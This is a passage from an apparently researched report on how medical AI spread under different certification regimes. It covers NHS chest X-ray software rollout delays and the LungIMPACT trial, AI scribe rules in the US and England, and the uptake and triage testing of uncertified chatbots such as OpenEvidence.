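NHS England had expected contracts in November 2023 and the first use on patients in December. The months in this table are based on the actual dates the evaluators give for the three networks they followed closely.

| Network | Contract signed | Contract late by | First trust live | Contract to first use | First use late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2024 | 4 months | September 2024 | 6 months | 9 months |
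| B | May 2024 | 6 months | July 2024 | 2 months | 7 months |
| C | September 2024 | 10 months | January 2025 | 4 months | 13 months |

The three networks reached first use a combined 29 months late, and 20 of those months had built up before anyone signed a contract. Procurement therefore caused about two thirds of the delay. Its share falls to a little over half if delay is measured to the date the last trust in each network went live, because some trusts in networks A and B did not start until December 2024.

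The networks were late partly because the plan allowed only one month between contract and first use, and none came close to meeting that. First use came 13 to 19 months after the funding was announced.

None of the delays that Ramsay and colleagues describe involved a supplier waiting for a certificate, because suppliers had to show compliance before they could bid. Certification may have delayed these companies by years at an earlier stage and kept others out altogether, but the programme's records can't show whether either happened. Even with central funding in place, buying, approving and installing a certified tool took a year or more.

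It is hard to tell how much of the delay after the contract came from local safety checks, IT or limited staff time, because trusts worked on all three at once. A missing safety approval could hold up installation, but the approval itself might be late because the committee met rarely or a radiologist was filling in the forms between clinics. Staff shortages probably caused much of the remaining delay. Trusts with a dedicated project manager moved more easily, while those without one gave the job to clinicians or IT staff on top of their normal work. This delayed the start in some places, according to Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the evaluators.

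The software was live in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025. By July 2026 it was in everyday use in 64 trusts and supported one in three chest X-rays in England, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026). If those trusts take about half of England's chest X-rays, the software supported roughly two thirds of the ones they took.

Counts of live trusts overstate how widely the software is used, because a trust can be live for only some of its patients. Phillips reports in *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey* that in September 2024 the trust introduced its chest X-ray software for patients referred by family doctors, and in March 2025 extended it to the emergency department.

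### Do local checks repeat the certificate's work?

Most of the local work in the English programme did not duplicate certification, though some of it did. Makers sometimes complain about such duplication, saying that hospitals put certified products through a second approval.

Certification and procurement overlapped most clearly in the scoring of bids. Panels judged clinical effectiveness, which is similar to what a notified body assesses when it reviews a maker's clinical evidence. But a panel has to choose the best of several certified products, while a notified body decides whether a single product is good enough to sell. Panels worked through whatever material each supplier chose to send. They could start from the evidence behind the CE mark if it were public and in a standard format.

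Clinical safety reviews mostly dealt with matters that no national or European body could settle. At one site, the review covered how the hospital would ensure that only trained staff used the AI. The software couldn't enforce this because logins to the imaging system were not individual, so the risk of untrained use came from the hospital's login system rather than the product. The hospital decided to keep a training log, but staff recognised that a log would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where more people come and go.

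Testing on local scans has a similar justification. Hospitals adjust the score at which the software flags an X-ray as abnormal, partly to avoid overloading their CT scanners. In the London test, CE-marked eye-screening systems differed widely in their false-alarm rates, so buyers can assume little from the mark alone.

The main waste came from trusts duplicating each other's work. Each had its own forms and committees, and many were unwilling or unable to process paperwork in another format, so 66 organisations assessed the same few products for much the same hazards.

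As an invented example, if the common part of a review takes ten staff days and the local part takes two, 66 separate reviews would take 792 staff days. If each of the 12 networks did the common part once and every trust added its local part, the total would be 252. Trusts could save this time without any change to certification if they agreed to accept each other's work.

Local checking was also weak once the tools were running, when it could have added most. Many trusts lacked the data to monitor the tools' effects. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, told the Nuffield Trust that he was most surprised by this lack of data and by the fact that the ability to monitor seemingly played no part in deciding which sites got funding.

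### What patients gained

The final evaluation, published in March 2026, found mixed results. Where the evaluators could measure it, the AI moved about 90% of images highly suspicious for cancer to the front of the queue. After the tools were introduced, the number of patients called for follow-up rose in some trusts and fell in others, for unclear reasons. Costs were lower than in the period just before the AI, and patients' health was negligibly better. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt, a risk that device certification doesn't cover.

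Distrust of AI does not seem to have been a major cause of the slow start. Some senior clinicians had worried before the software arrived about who would be accountable for a missed diagnosis, but staff generally liked it and found it reassuring.

A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence here because several networks made other changes at the same time. Ramsay and colleagues report that some of these changes were already reducing backlogs before the AI was switched on. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, LungIMPACT, that avoids this problem.

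The trial ran at five English trusts between July 2023 and December 2024 and used qXR, a CE-marked Class IIb product from the Indian company Qure.ai. The software analysed every X-ray. On randomly chosen days it also alerted the department to suspicious ones so that staff could read those first. On the other days, staff read the X-rays in the usual order. The researchers analysed 93,326 X-rays, all requested by family doctors and other primary care staff.

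| Median time from X-ray to | With AI prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Reports came 13 hours sooner, but no later step was clearly faster. The CT figure looks odd because it includes many scans unrelated to the X-ray, but among scans done within two weeks, the time was also the same in both groups, at eight days. The trial included 558 cancers, and its margin of error for time to diagnosis runs from 17% faster to 16% slower, so it can't rule out a small gain of about a week.

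Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, says the bottleneck is "everything that happens next" after an X-ray is reported, not the reporting itself. He is quoted in UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, a summary from one of the hospitals involved. The English standard is a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day, but only 477 patients in the whole trial had one within 72 hours. In an earlier, much smaller study without AI, by some of the same researchers, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients straight for a scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

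Readers could see the software's findings on every day of the LungIMPACT trial, so it did not compare AI with no AI. Those findings might still help in other ways. In 53 of the patients with cancer, the AI marked the X-ray as abnormal but the human report did not. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the AI and the human report found something abnormal.

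Taking every AI warning seriously would be expensive, however. The software and the human report disagreed on 30% of X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, but that total includes 1,756 cases that nobody reviewed.)

The rules on use also limit how much time such software can save. In the national programme, staff had to finish their own reading of a scan before looking at the AI's, in line with British regulation that treats these tools as support for a human decision. The software therefore couldn't speed up their reading and could save time only by changing the order in which scans were read. LungIMPACT tested this use, and eight of the ten networks that the evaluators studied had bought their software partly for it.

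The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what is worth using, had not recommended any AI product for reading chest X-rays when the trial was published. The CE mark was enough to qualify a product for the programme without a NICE recommendation.

In June 2026, less than three months after the LungIMPACT results, the government nevertheless promised £20 million to extend the rollout to every English trust by 2029. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* says that more than four million people have already had a faster diagnosis or all-clear because of the technology. Pulse's *Chest X-ray AI tool to be rolled out across NHS* reports the early data that the government cites, in which radiologists took an average of four days to analyse an X-ray with the tool and eight without. The AI is unlikely to have caused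 all of that difference, given the other changes under way. Even if it did, a quicker report is the one benefit that LungIMPACT also found, and in that study it did not lead to a measurably quicker diagnosis.

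## AI note-taking in the United States and England

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, have spread under different rules in the United States and England. American companies generally sell them without FDA authorisation, which the law allows. In England, the health service insisted in 2025 that most scribes needed medical device status, but the regulator said in July 2026 that scribes that only write up a consultation are not medical devices. The same kind of product can therefore be compared across the two countries and, in England, before and after the rules changed.

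### Why American scribes need no FDA authorisation

The 2016 law that exempted some decision support software from the device rules also exempted software for administrative support and, under certain conditions, for keeping patient records. A scribe that turns a conversation into a draft note looks like clerical software, so its maker can sell it as exempt. The case for exemption is weaker if the scribe also suggests diagnoses, because it would then have to pass the four-part test that sepsis alerts fail.

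Researchers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University argue that this gap in regulation puts patients and clinicians at risk, according to Medical Economics (2025). Their concern is reasonable because the next doctor to read a note will usually treat it as fact. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which clinicians caught AI scribes confusing "did" with "did not".

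### How far scribes have spread in American hospitals

The best count comes from *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study in the American Journal of Managed Care by Ilana Graetz and a colleague at Emory University. Out of 6,561 hospitals, they identified 2,784 that used Epic's records software. Epic's marketplace for other companies' add-ons listed 12 AI scribes in June 2025. With Epic's permission, the researchers obtained the names of health systems that had installed one or were installing one. By that measure, 1,744 of the 2,784 hospitals (62.6%) had adopted a scribe.

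This is a generous measure of adoption. The researchers counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter if the system had a scribe, so a 20-hospital system setting one up in a few clinics would count as 20 adopters. The study also left out hospitals with other records software. If none of those had a scribe, the national figure would be 27%, though some surely did. The researchers cite a separate survey in which every health system that replied was using scribes.

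A hospital's adoption of AI scribes is also a poor guide to how much its doctors use them. Derksen and colleagues cite an American study in which the heaviest 30% of users accounted for 90% of scribe use.

Uptake was uneven even though no hospital had to wait for a certificate. After adjusting for other differences, the Emory researchers estimated adoption at 70% among non-profit hospitals, 45% among government hospitals and 29% among for-profit ones. Hospitals with healthier finances and heavier workloads were also more likely to have an AI scribe.

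### What American hospitals rely on instead

Without a certificate to rely on, an American hospital typically tries a scribe on a small scale, negotiates a contract with the supplier and requires clinicians to check each note before signing it. Reputation probably matters too. Three products (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80% of the installations in hospitals that use Epic.

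Small trials are better at showing whether doctors like an AI scribe than whether its notes are accurate. Most published studies of scribes measure time spent on notes, work after hours and how burdened clinicians feel. A scribe that wrote fluent notes with occasional serious mistakes could score well on all three measures.

A contract can specify who pays if something goes wrong and give the hospital the right to check the tool's performance. Large health systems can presumably get such terms more easily than small ones.

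That leaves the clinician's review as the main defence against a wrong note. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, warns that clinicians may review notes less carefully as they come to rely on AI scribes, Healthcare Dive reports. Some errors are also hard to spot. If a patient says something unclear, a human scribe might ask what they meant, but the software picks one interpretation without flagging the ambiguity.

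Careful review also reduces the time that a scribe saves. Derksen and colleagues summarise American studies that measured time in the records software and found savings of up to 20 minutes a day, or one minute per patient for a doctor who sees 20. Some doctors found that the notes were too long and needed heavy editing.

### England's rule of 2025

NHS England published its first guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. It said that products that only transcribe were "likely not medical devices", but those that use generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device", as quoted in HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). Since few doctors want a raw transcript, summarising products probably made up most of the market.

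Six weeks later, on 9 June, NHS England took a harder line. Its chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, warned in a letter that non-compliant scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), advice from a committee that represents local GPs, sets out what the letter required. Scribes that summarise needed Class I device status, and those that give diagnoses or management plans needed at least Class IIa. NHS organisations had to stop using products that fell short, and they or their individual clinicians would be liable if they continued.

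Class I status is easy to obtain because makers self-certify, but they must still monitor a registered device's safety after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA.

Device status was only one of many requirements. Practices had to complete a clinical safety assessment and a data protection assessment before using a scribe. They also needed a trained clinical safety officer, and SSLMCs, another body that represents GPs, called it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own.

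Few suppliers advertised that they met the device requirement. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint, searched the web and official databases in November 2025 and found 118 scribes on sale. Only nine explicitly claimed Class I status, and the search found only six of those on the MHRA's register. More products may have been registered, since a maker can register a device without mentioning it on its website. But a GP trying to follow the notice would have struggled to tell which products complied.

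NHS England created a national registry of suppliers. In its application notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), it asked suppliers for proof of Class I medical device registration, security and data protection documents, and evidence that their product had already benefited the NHS. Staff checked that each application was complete but did not test the software. The demand for NHS evidence may have been harder on newcomers than the device registration requirement, because a company needs NHS customers before it can produce that evidence.

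The registry opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers, according to NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026). Patient Safety Learning reports that this was about a fifth of the companies thought to be supplying the NHS, in a market some called the "Wild West".

### Where the regulator drew the line

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published its own guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. Under this guidance, a scribe is a medical device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments. It is not a device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts letters from existing information, or suggests billing-style clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud, provided a clinician reviews the result.

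One of the MHRA's examples is a scribe with an optional "insights" button. The insights can include suggested diagnoses and treatments, and the sales material promotes them. The MHRA treats this scribe as a device, even though the maker describes it as purely administrative and warns users that the insights don't replace ordinary diagnosis.

In another example, two scribes work in the same way, and both only summarise the consultation. The maker of one presents it as a tool for paperwork, so it is not a medical device and needs no certificate. The maker of the other claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", which makes it a device. It would probably fall into Class IIa, because the MHRA counts a claim to support clinicians in diagnosis as direct diagnosis. Its maker would then need outside certification.

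A buyer could not use the certificate to compare the quality of these two scribes, because they differ only in their advertising. The rule gives makers a good reason to make modest claims in their advertising. The 2025 rule had encouraged the opposite, because a company that registered a plain summarising tool as a device was in effect declaring a medical purpose for it.

The MHRA was interpreting the same 2002 regulations that were in force when NHS England sent its notice. On the MHRA's reading, many of the scribes that NHS England had called non-compliant had always been exempt from the device rules, though some may not have met other NHS rules on data or clinical safety.

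Those other rules still apply. The registry remains open, but it now requires device registration only where applicable, according to Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*.

An update can also turn an exempt scribe into a regulated device after a hospital has bought it. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter sent to hospitals on the day the guidance came out, NHS England and the MHRA said that scribes were likely to take on more advanced tasks, such as ordering medicines or tests. The MHRA's examples of devices also include a scribe that decides which tests a patient needs and orders them without a clinician's approval. The two bodies told hospitals to check for changes that would make a scribe a device.

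An exempt scribe can still cause harm. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of GPs, found that 14% of those using scribes reported frequent errors with implications they rated as significant to critical. England's health safety investigators had opened an inquiry into scribes by August 2026, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

### Use in English general practice

The table lists rule changes alongside the available usage counts. The GP figures cover the whole UK, but most GPs work in England.

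| Date | Rules in England | Measured use |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | | About 6% of GPs use generative AI for documentation |
| April 2025 | First guidance: scribes that summarise are probably devices | |
| June 2025 | Notice to stop using non-compliant scribes | |
| August 2025 | | 14% of 1,003 GPs use a scribe |
| September–October 2025 | | 40% of 598 GPs use a scribe |
| January 2026 | Registry opens | |
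| March 2026 | | 13 of 205 hospital trusts have announced adoption |
| July 2026 | MHRA says scribes that only summarise are not devices | |

The first figure is an estimate from a survey that Derksen and colleagues cite, in which 20% of GPs used generative AI and 29% of those used it for documentation. The estimate may include GPs who pasted notes into a general chatbot.

Scribe use can't plausibly have risen from 14% to 40% in about a month, so the two surveys must have reached different kinds of GP. Derksen's team recruited through a market research company that paid each GP £20. Men made up 58% of the sample but 41% of GPs in England, and men were more likely to use scribes. But correcting for sex and job role raised the estimate to 43%, so any bias must have another source, perhaps who agrees to answer a survey about scribes.

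The lower figure fits better with other evidence. In *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, the RCGP, the GPs' professional body, reports its 2025 survey. Of the 2,108 GPs who answered questions about AI, only 28% used any kind of AI at work. Unless use rose very quickly during 2025, the share using scribes was probably well below 40%.

Most GPs in Derksen's survey had not waited for anyone to approve a product. Among current users, 63% had chosen their scribe on a colleague's recommendation, 26% said their practice had commissioned it, and 13% named a regional health board (they could give more than one reason). Users named 34 different scribes, though more than half used Heidi Health.

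Of the 216 current users who described what they did with their scribe, 20 mentioned a use beyond note-taking: help with clinical decisions, such as suggesting possible diagnoses. Such use doesn't turn an exempt tool into a medical device, because its status depends on the maker's claims.

### Use in English hospitals

Hospitals seem to have moved more slowly. Concordance's *NHS digital scribe coverage map*, the only count of NHS trusts, lists 13 of 205 trusts by mid-March 2026. The count is unofficial and based on public announcements, so it will have missed trusts that adopted a scribe without announcing it.

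Some of the projects were large. University Hospitals of Leicester and its partners in Northamptonshire signed a four-year contract in March 2026 for a scribe to cover 10,000 clinicians, according to Concordance's *NHS digital scribes*. Think Digital Partners' *Oracle rolls out clinical AI note taking tool across NHS* (2026) reports that three trusts began to extend Oracle's scribe in February 2026, after trials. Oracle was not among the 30 suppliers on the registry in October 2026, so hospitals evidently don't treat being listed as essential.

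NHS England bases much of its enthusiasm for AI scribes on a trial of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites. With a scribe, clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. NHS England also says that scribes could save up to two or three minutes per consultation. An 8.2% cut would save about two minutes in a 24-minute appointment but only 49 seconds in a ten-minute GP appointment, though a scribe may also save time on notes after the patient leaves.

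Clinicians who save time with AI scribes may not see more patients. Shand and Morris (2026), in *Ambient voice technology in health care*, found many studies showing that scribes cut documentation time but very few that tracked how clinicians used the time saved. They expect much of it to go towards relieving pressure on clinicians unless managers plan otherwise.

A reported 63% of American hospitals that use Epic have adopted a scribe, compared with 6% of English trusts. The 2025 rule does not account for the whole gap. The American figure comes from a supplier's customer records and includes unfinished installations, while the English figure comes from press releases. American hospitals in the study could also choose a scribe from a marketplace built around their records software. English trusts use many different systems, and the NIHR HealthTech Research Centre in Sustainable Innovation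 names Royal Devon as the first to integrate a scribe fully with its records. English trusts took more than a year to start using even certified, centrally funded chest-scan software, so a slow start for scribes is not unusual.

### Did the 2025 rule slow uptake?

In Derksen's survey, 12 of the 136 GPs who had given up an AI scribe cited an official request to stop. If they would otherwise have continued, the request reduced the number of users by about one in 20 (12 out of 252).

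The true effect could be larger. Another 44 former users blamed a lack of support from their practice, and some practices may have withdrawn support because of the notice. Counting all 44 would raise the loss to roughly one user in five, which is surely too high because some of these GPs stopped before the notice existed. On average, former users stopped 6.6 months before the survey, which would be around March 2025.

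The rule may have had more effect on GPs who were not yet using a scribe. In the August survey, 39% of GPs intended to adopt one soon, nearly three times the share already using one. Some may have been waiting for clearer rules. The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said that NHS organisations, suppliers and clinicians had been asking where the regulatory line was, according to HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026). Hospitals were probably more cautious than GPs, because a trust has managers whose job is to act on such notices. The trade press understood the message as an order to stop projects, as in Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025).

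Some suppliers may also have rushed their paperwork. After the notice, T-Pro stated that its scribe met or exceeded all of NHS England's requirements, but also that the product was still "undergoing" Class I registration, which was one of them. The preprint found only nine products claiming Class I status in November 2025, yet two months later 19 suppliers were on the registry, all supposedly with proof of registration. Either the others had never advertised their status or they had registered in time to apply. If they self-certified in a hurry, that would have done little to improve the software.

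Suppliers on the registry take a more favourable view. Tandem Health's *Welcoming the AVT Self-Certification Registry* (2026) argues that the challenge for scribes is now confidence rather than capability, and that the registry helps to build confidence. Tandem is listed and gains if buyers avoid unlisted suppliers, but the argument makes sense for a cautious buyer. Derksen and colleagues note that professional bodies had advised GPs to use only scribes registered as devices, so registration removed at least one reason to reject a scribe. A shared file of evidence also means each trust doesn't have to ask every supplier for the same documents.

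It is harder to find anyone whom the registry persuaded to use a scribe. Price-Forbes called it a "tactical response" to the NHS's use of scribes, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*. Heidi Health and Accurx, the two scribes most popular with GPs in autumn 2025, are on the October 2026 list in NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, but they had won their users before the registry existed. The contract in Leicester and Northamptonshire came two months after the registry opened, but trusts usually take longer than that to buy software, so the purchasing process had probably begun before then.

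Technical integration may have affected uptake more than device status did. In Derksen's survey, 55% of current users had a scribe built into their computer system, compared with 28% of those who had stopped using one. Essex LMC complained in January 2026 that NHS teams were slow to approve some suppliers' connections to GP records, which left practices on different systems with unequal access. A supplier that had completed its Class I registration could still be waiting for the NHS to approve its connection.

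### What the dates can and cannot show

English GPs took up AI scribes in substantial numbers without a trusted certificate. Scribes were in wide use before the registry opened, and many GPs kept using them after the notice to stop using non-compliant products. If GPs had insisted on certification, the market would probably not have grown as it did, since only nine of 118 products claimed Class I status. But the most popular scribes may well have been registered, so it is unclear how many GPs were breaking the rule.

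The dates can't show how much faster uptake would have been without the notice. No survey asked the same group of GPs about scribes before and after June 2025, and the London trial's results came out only three months later. Concordance attributes a wave of buying to those results. A rise in use that autumn could therefore be due to the trial's good publicity, even if the notice discouraged uptake.

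The reversal in July 2026 doesn't isolate the effect of certification either, because on the same day NHS England promised hospitals national support for adopting scribes, including help with implementation and buying. If use rises over the next year, the exemption and the extra help will both be plausible causes. The registry grew from 19 suppliers in January to 30 in October, but it had reopened to applicants in February, so many of the new suppliers may have joined before the rules changed.

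The main official study will not settle the question either. *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* (Morris, Shand and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to measure the effect of scribes on productivity and costs at four trusts and to publish results in February 2027. The study will include only products registered with the MHRA and listed on the registry, so it will have no uncertified scribes for comparison. Suppliers' usage logs would be more useful. If Heidi Health published the number of consultations it recorded each week, a sharp drop after 9 June 2025 would be hard to attribute to anything but the notice.

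## Medical chatbots used without certification

Doctors and patients use medical chatbots that, like AI scribes, have no device certificate. Chatbots are riskier than scribes because they answer questions about what to do next, while scribes mostly write down what doctors and patients have already said.

The best-documented chatbot for doctors is OpenEvidence, which Daniel Nadler and Zachary Ziegler founded in 2021. A doctor types a question in ordinary language and within seconds gets a summary of the medical literature with citations, according to datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*. The company licenses articles from leading journals to produce its answers.

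### How many doctors use OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence told NBC News that about 65% of US doctors used its AI tool in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters (*Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*). Seven months before that report, Bloomberg had put the share of doctors who had signed up at 50%, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*.

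A study published in JAMA in October 2026 covered 270 million questions from 950,000 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, contrasts this growth with electronic health records, which he says spread slowly until the government intervened.

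About 90% of users return from one month to the next, according to iamedicale's *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the study. According to the same summary, three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company. The study is therefore not fully independent, though counting monthly users leaves less room for bias than judging quality would.

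OpenEvidence's claims about daily use are harder to believe. AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* quotes a company estimate that 40% of US doctors use it every day. In a July press release, OpenEvidence (2026) raised that to a majority of doctors "on average". If 65% of doctors use the service in a month and more than half use it on a typical day, over three quarters of its users must open it daily. But 27 million encounters among roughly 700,000 clinicians is an average of about 38 each a month, or little more than one a day. Some clinicians surely have far more, which leaves fewer for the rest.

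An independent survey also suggests lower use. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), only 39% of doctors said they used any AI to summarise research and standards of care, which is OpenEvidence's main function. The survey ended in early February, so growth since then explains some of the gap. Some doctors may also think of OpenEvidence as a search engine rather than as AI in their practice. Even so, the 65% figure probably includes many people who use it only occasionally.

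In a July press release, the company promotes another study, NOHARM, by a research network led by doctors from Stanford and Harvard. The study recruited 101 American doctors to work through real clinical cases, and one group could use any tool they liked. That group used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and all other outside chatbots combined in 19.8%. The company calls this revealed preference and a sign of trust. A lead of 2.5 percentage points in one group of a 101-person study is weak evidence for that, and the doctors in that group used no outside chatbot in more than half of their responses.

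### How it got past the hospital

A doctor can start using OpenEvidence without asking anyone. Signing up requires only the identification number that the US government gives to licensed providers, and the service is free because drug and device companies pay to advertise on it, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). Hospitals don't have to buy it or connect it to their records. In England, hospitals took a year or more to buy and connect certified chest-scan software.

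Advertising also removes the need for insurance payment. Authorisation helped Heartflow most clearly by opening the way to a billing code, which is of little use to a company that doesn't send bills. The drawback of advertising is that drug companies are paying to reach doctors just when those doctors are choosing a treatment.

Doctors can also ask a chatbot basic questions, such as which antibiotic to give a pregnant woman with a kidney infection, without identifying the patient. Such questions need not raise the privacy problems of a tool that reads medical records. iamedicale advises doctors never to enter details that could identify a patient.

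A service that summarises published research and cites its sources has a good legal case for the decision-support exemption, especially if it claims to inform doctors rather than diagnose patients. OpenEvidence goes a little further in its marketing, describing how clinicians use the service for "high-stakes clinical decisions".

In the JAMA study, 51.9% of doctors' questions to the software concerned clinical decisions, including 33.1% about treatment and 13.9% about diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of doctors' questions fell outside their own field, where they are least able to spot a wrong answer. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found that the software avoided inventing references but sometimes misinterpreted real ones. Doctors would have to open the cited paper to notice the error, and they may not do so if they want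 an answer in seconds.

### What employers knew

Lohr (2026) reports in *Have a thorny medical question?* that about 3,000 of the 9,000 doctors at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, were regularly using OpenEvidence, a clinical tool, before their leaders knew how popular it was. The leaders found out in a 2025 meeting with OpenEvidence, and one Mount Sinai doctor called it an "aha" moment for them.

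A doctor who uses an exempt chatbot without approval may break an employer's policy, but the chatbot is not non-compliant, because it needs no certificate. Employers usually worry most about patient data, and doctors share that concern. In the AMA's survey, 71% of doctors were concerned about privacy when using AI tools their institution did not provide, compared with 42% for tools it did.

A ban would be hard to enforce, since doctors can use a chatbot on their own phones. Employers can instead offer an approved tool with a contract that protects patient data, and suppliers have begun to provide such tools. In April 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, which verifies users' provider numbers and offers an optional agreement under US health privacy law, according to Vera Health, a competitor.

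Some large hospitals also test AI themselves. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres scrutinise AI tools closely, but it is often unclear who should make sure the tools keep working well. Hospitals can't scrutinise tools they don't know their staff are using.

### Patients and the triage tests

Patients have even fewer obstacles, because they can open a general chatbot such as ChatGPT without a provider number. Doctors hear about only some of this use. In the AMA's survey, 30% thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so, and 29% had never had a patient mention it. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health.

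In the survey, 70% of doctors thought patients' use of general chatbots for health information was positive or made no difference. But nearly half would rarely or never want patients to use AI to interpret scans or pathology results. Doctors were divided on whether patients should ask AI about new symptoms before a visit, with 40% in favour at least sometimes and 35% mostly or entirely against.

A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health assistant, gives some support to the doctors who oppose it. For 51.6% of true emergencies, the assistant recommended less urgent care than clinicians thought necessary. Mentioning other people's opinions in the prompt could also sway its recommendations.

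That result is limited because the test used written cases, whereas a real patient can add details or answer follow-up questions. Vera Health dates the report of the test to February 2026, and AI models have improved quickly since, so the current version may do better. The test also can't show what patients would have done without the chatbot. Bad advice does little harm to someone who would have stayed at home anyway, but it could be fatal to someone who would otherwise have called an ambulance.

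Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test of triage*, gave OpenEvidence the same test. They used 60 descriptions of 30 medical scenarios, half with objective clinical data and half with symptoms alone, and varied details such as the patient's background to produce 960 prompts. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, and other people's opinions made no measurable difference.

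It was no better than ChatGPT Health at avoiding false alarms, recommending too much care in 68.0% of the cases that patients could have managed at home, compared with 64.8%. It also declined to give a triage level in 65 of the 960 responses, all for less urgent cases described by symptoms alone.

OpenEvidence missed 25% of the emergencies described by symptoms alone and none of those that included objective data. Patients at home often have only symptoms to report, so a tool that is safe for doctors could still be unsafe for patients. A useful certificate would have to specify the intended user as well as the model tested.

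The wider evidence on OpenEvidence is thin, with just 11 studies found by the systematic review. In one small test, *Promise or Precaution*, clinicians in six countries rated about 88% of searches as completely or almost entirely accurate, but they were also the study's authors. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did better than OpenEvidence in a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone, but warns that those models may have been trained on medical exam questions. Spichak, reporting on the dispute that followed, found a lack of independent data on whether either kind of tool helps patients.

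In September 2026, an OpenEvidence model became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). But most published tests cover exams and diagnosis, while doctors ask more than twice as many questions about treatment as about diagnosis. Better exam scores therefore won't settle how well chatbots answer the questions doctors ask.

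### What the FDA regulates

The FDA doesn't currently oversee consumer chatbots, according to MedTech Dive. A general chatbot can answer a question about chest pain without being a medical device because its maker doesn't sell it for that purpose. Wellness tools are also exempt from device review if they stay within certain limits, which the FDA has recently loosened. In 2024, for example, Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give personalised wellness advice, and said the feature did not require a submission to the FDA.

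The chatbots that patients use most currently have the least oversight. The FDA has started to consider stricter rules for generative AI that does count as a device. On 18 August, it announced a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also suggests tighter controls on tools for patients, who are less likely than clinicians to notice mistakes, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

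The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which could reduce delay. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments and has not yet settled its policy.

Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Many developers are sticking to uses such as administration until the FDA explains what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". So certification may be holding back AI for riskier medical tasks even as exempt chatbots spread.

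### Whether the FDA has authorised a language model

Around September 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. But the agency had already cleared UpDoc, an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, on 23 December 2025, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Another law firm, Steptoe, reports that the company calls UpDoc the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models".

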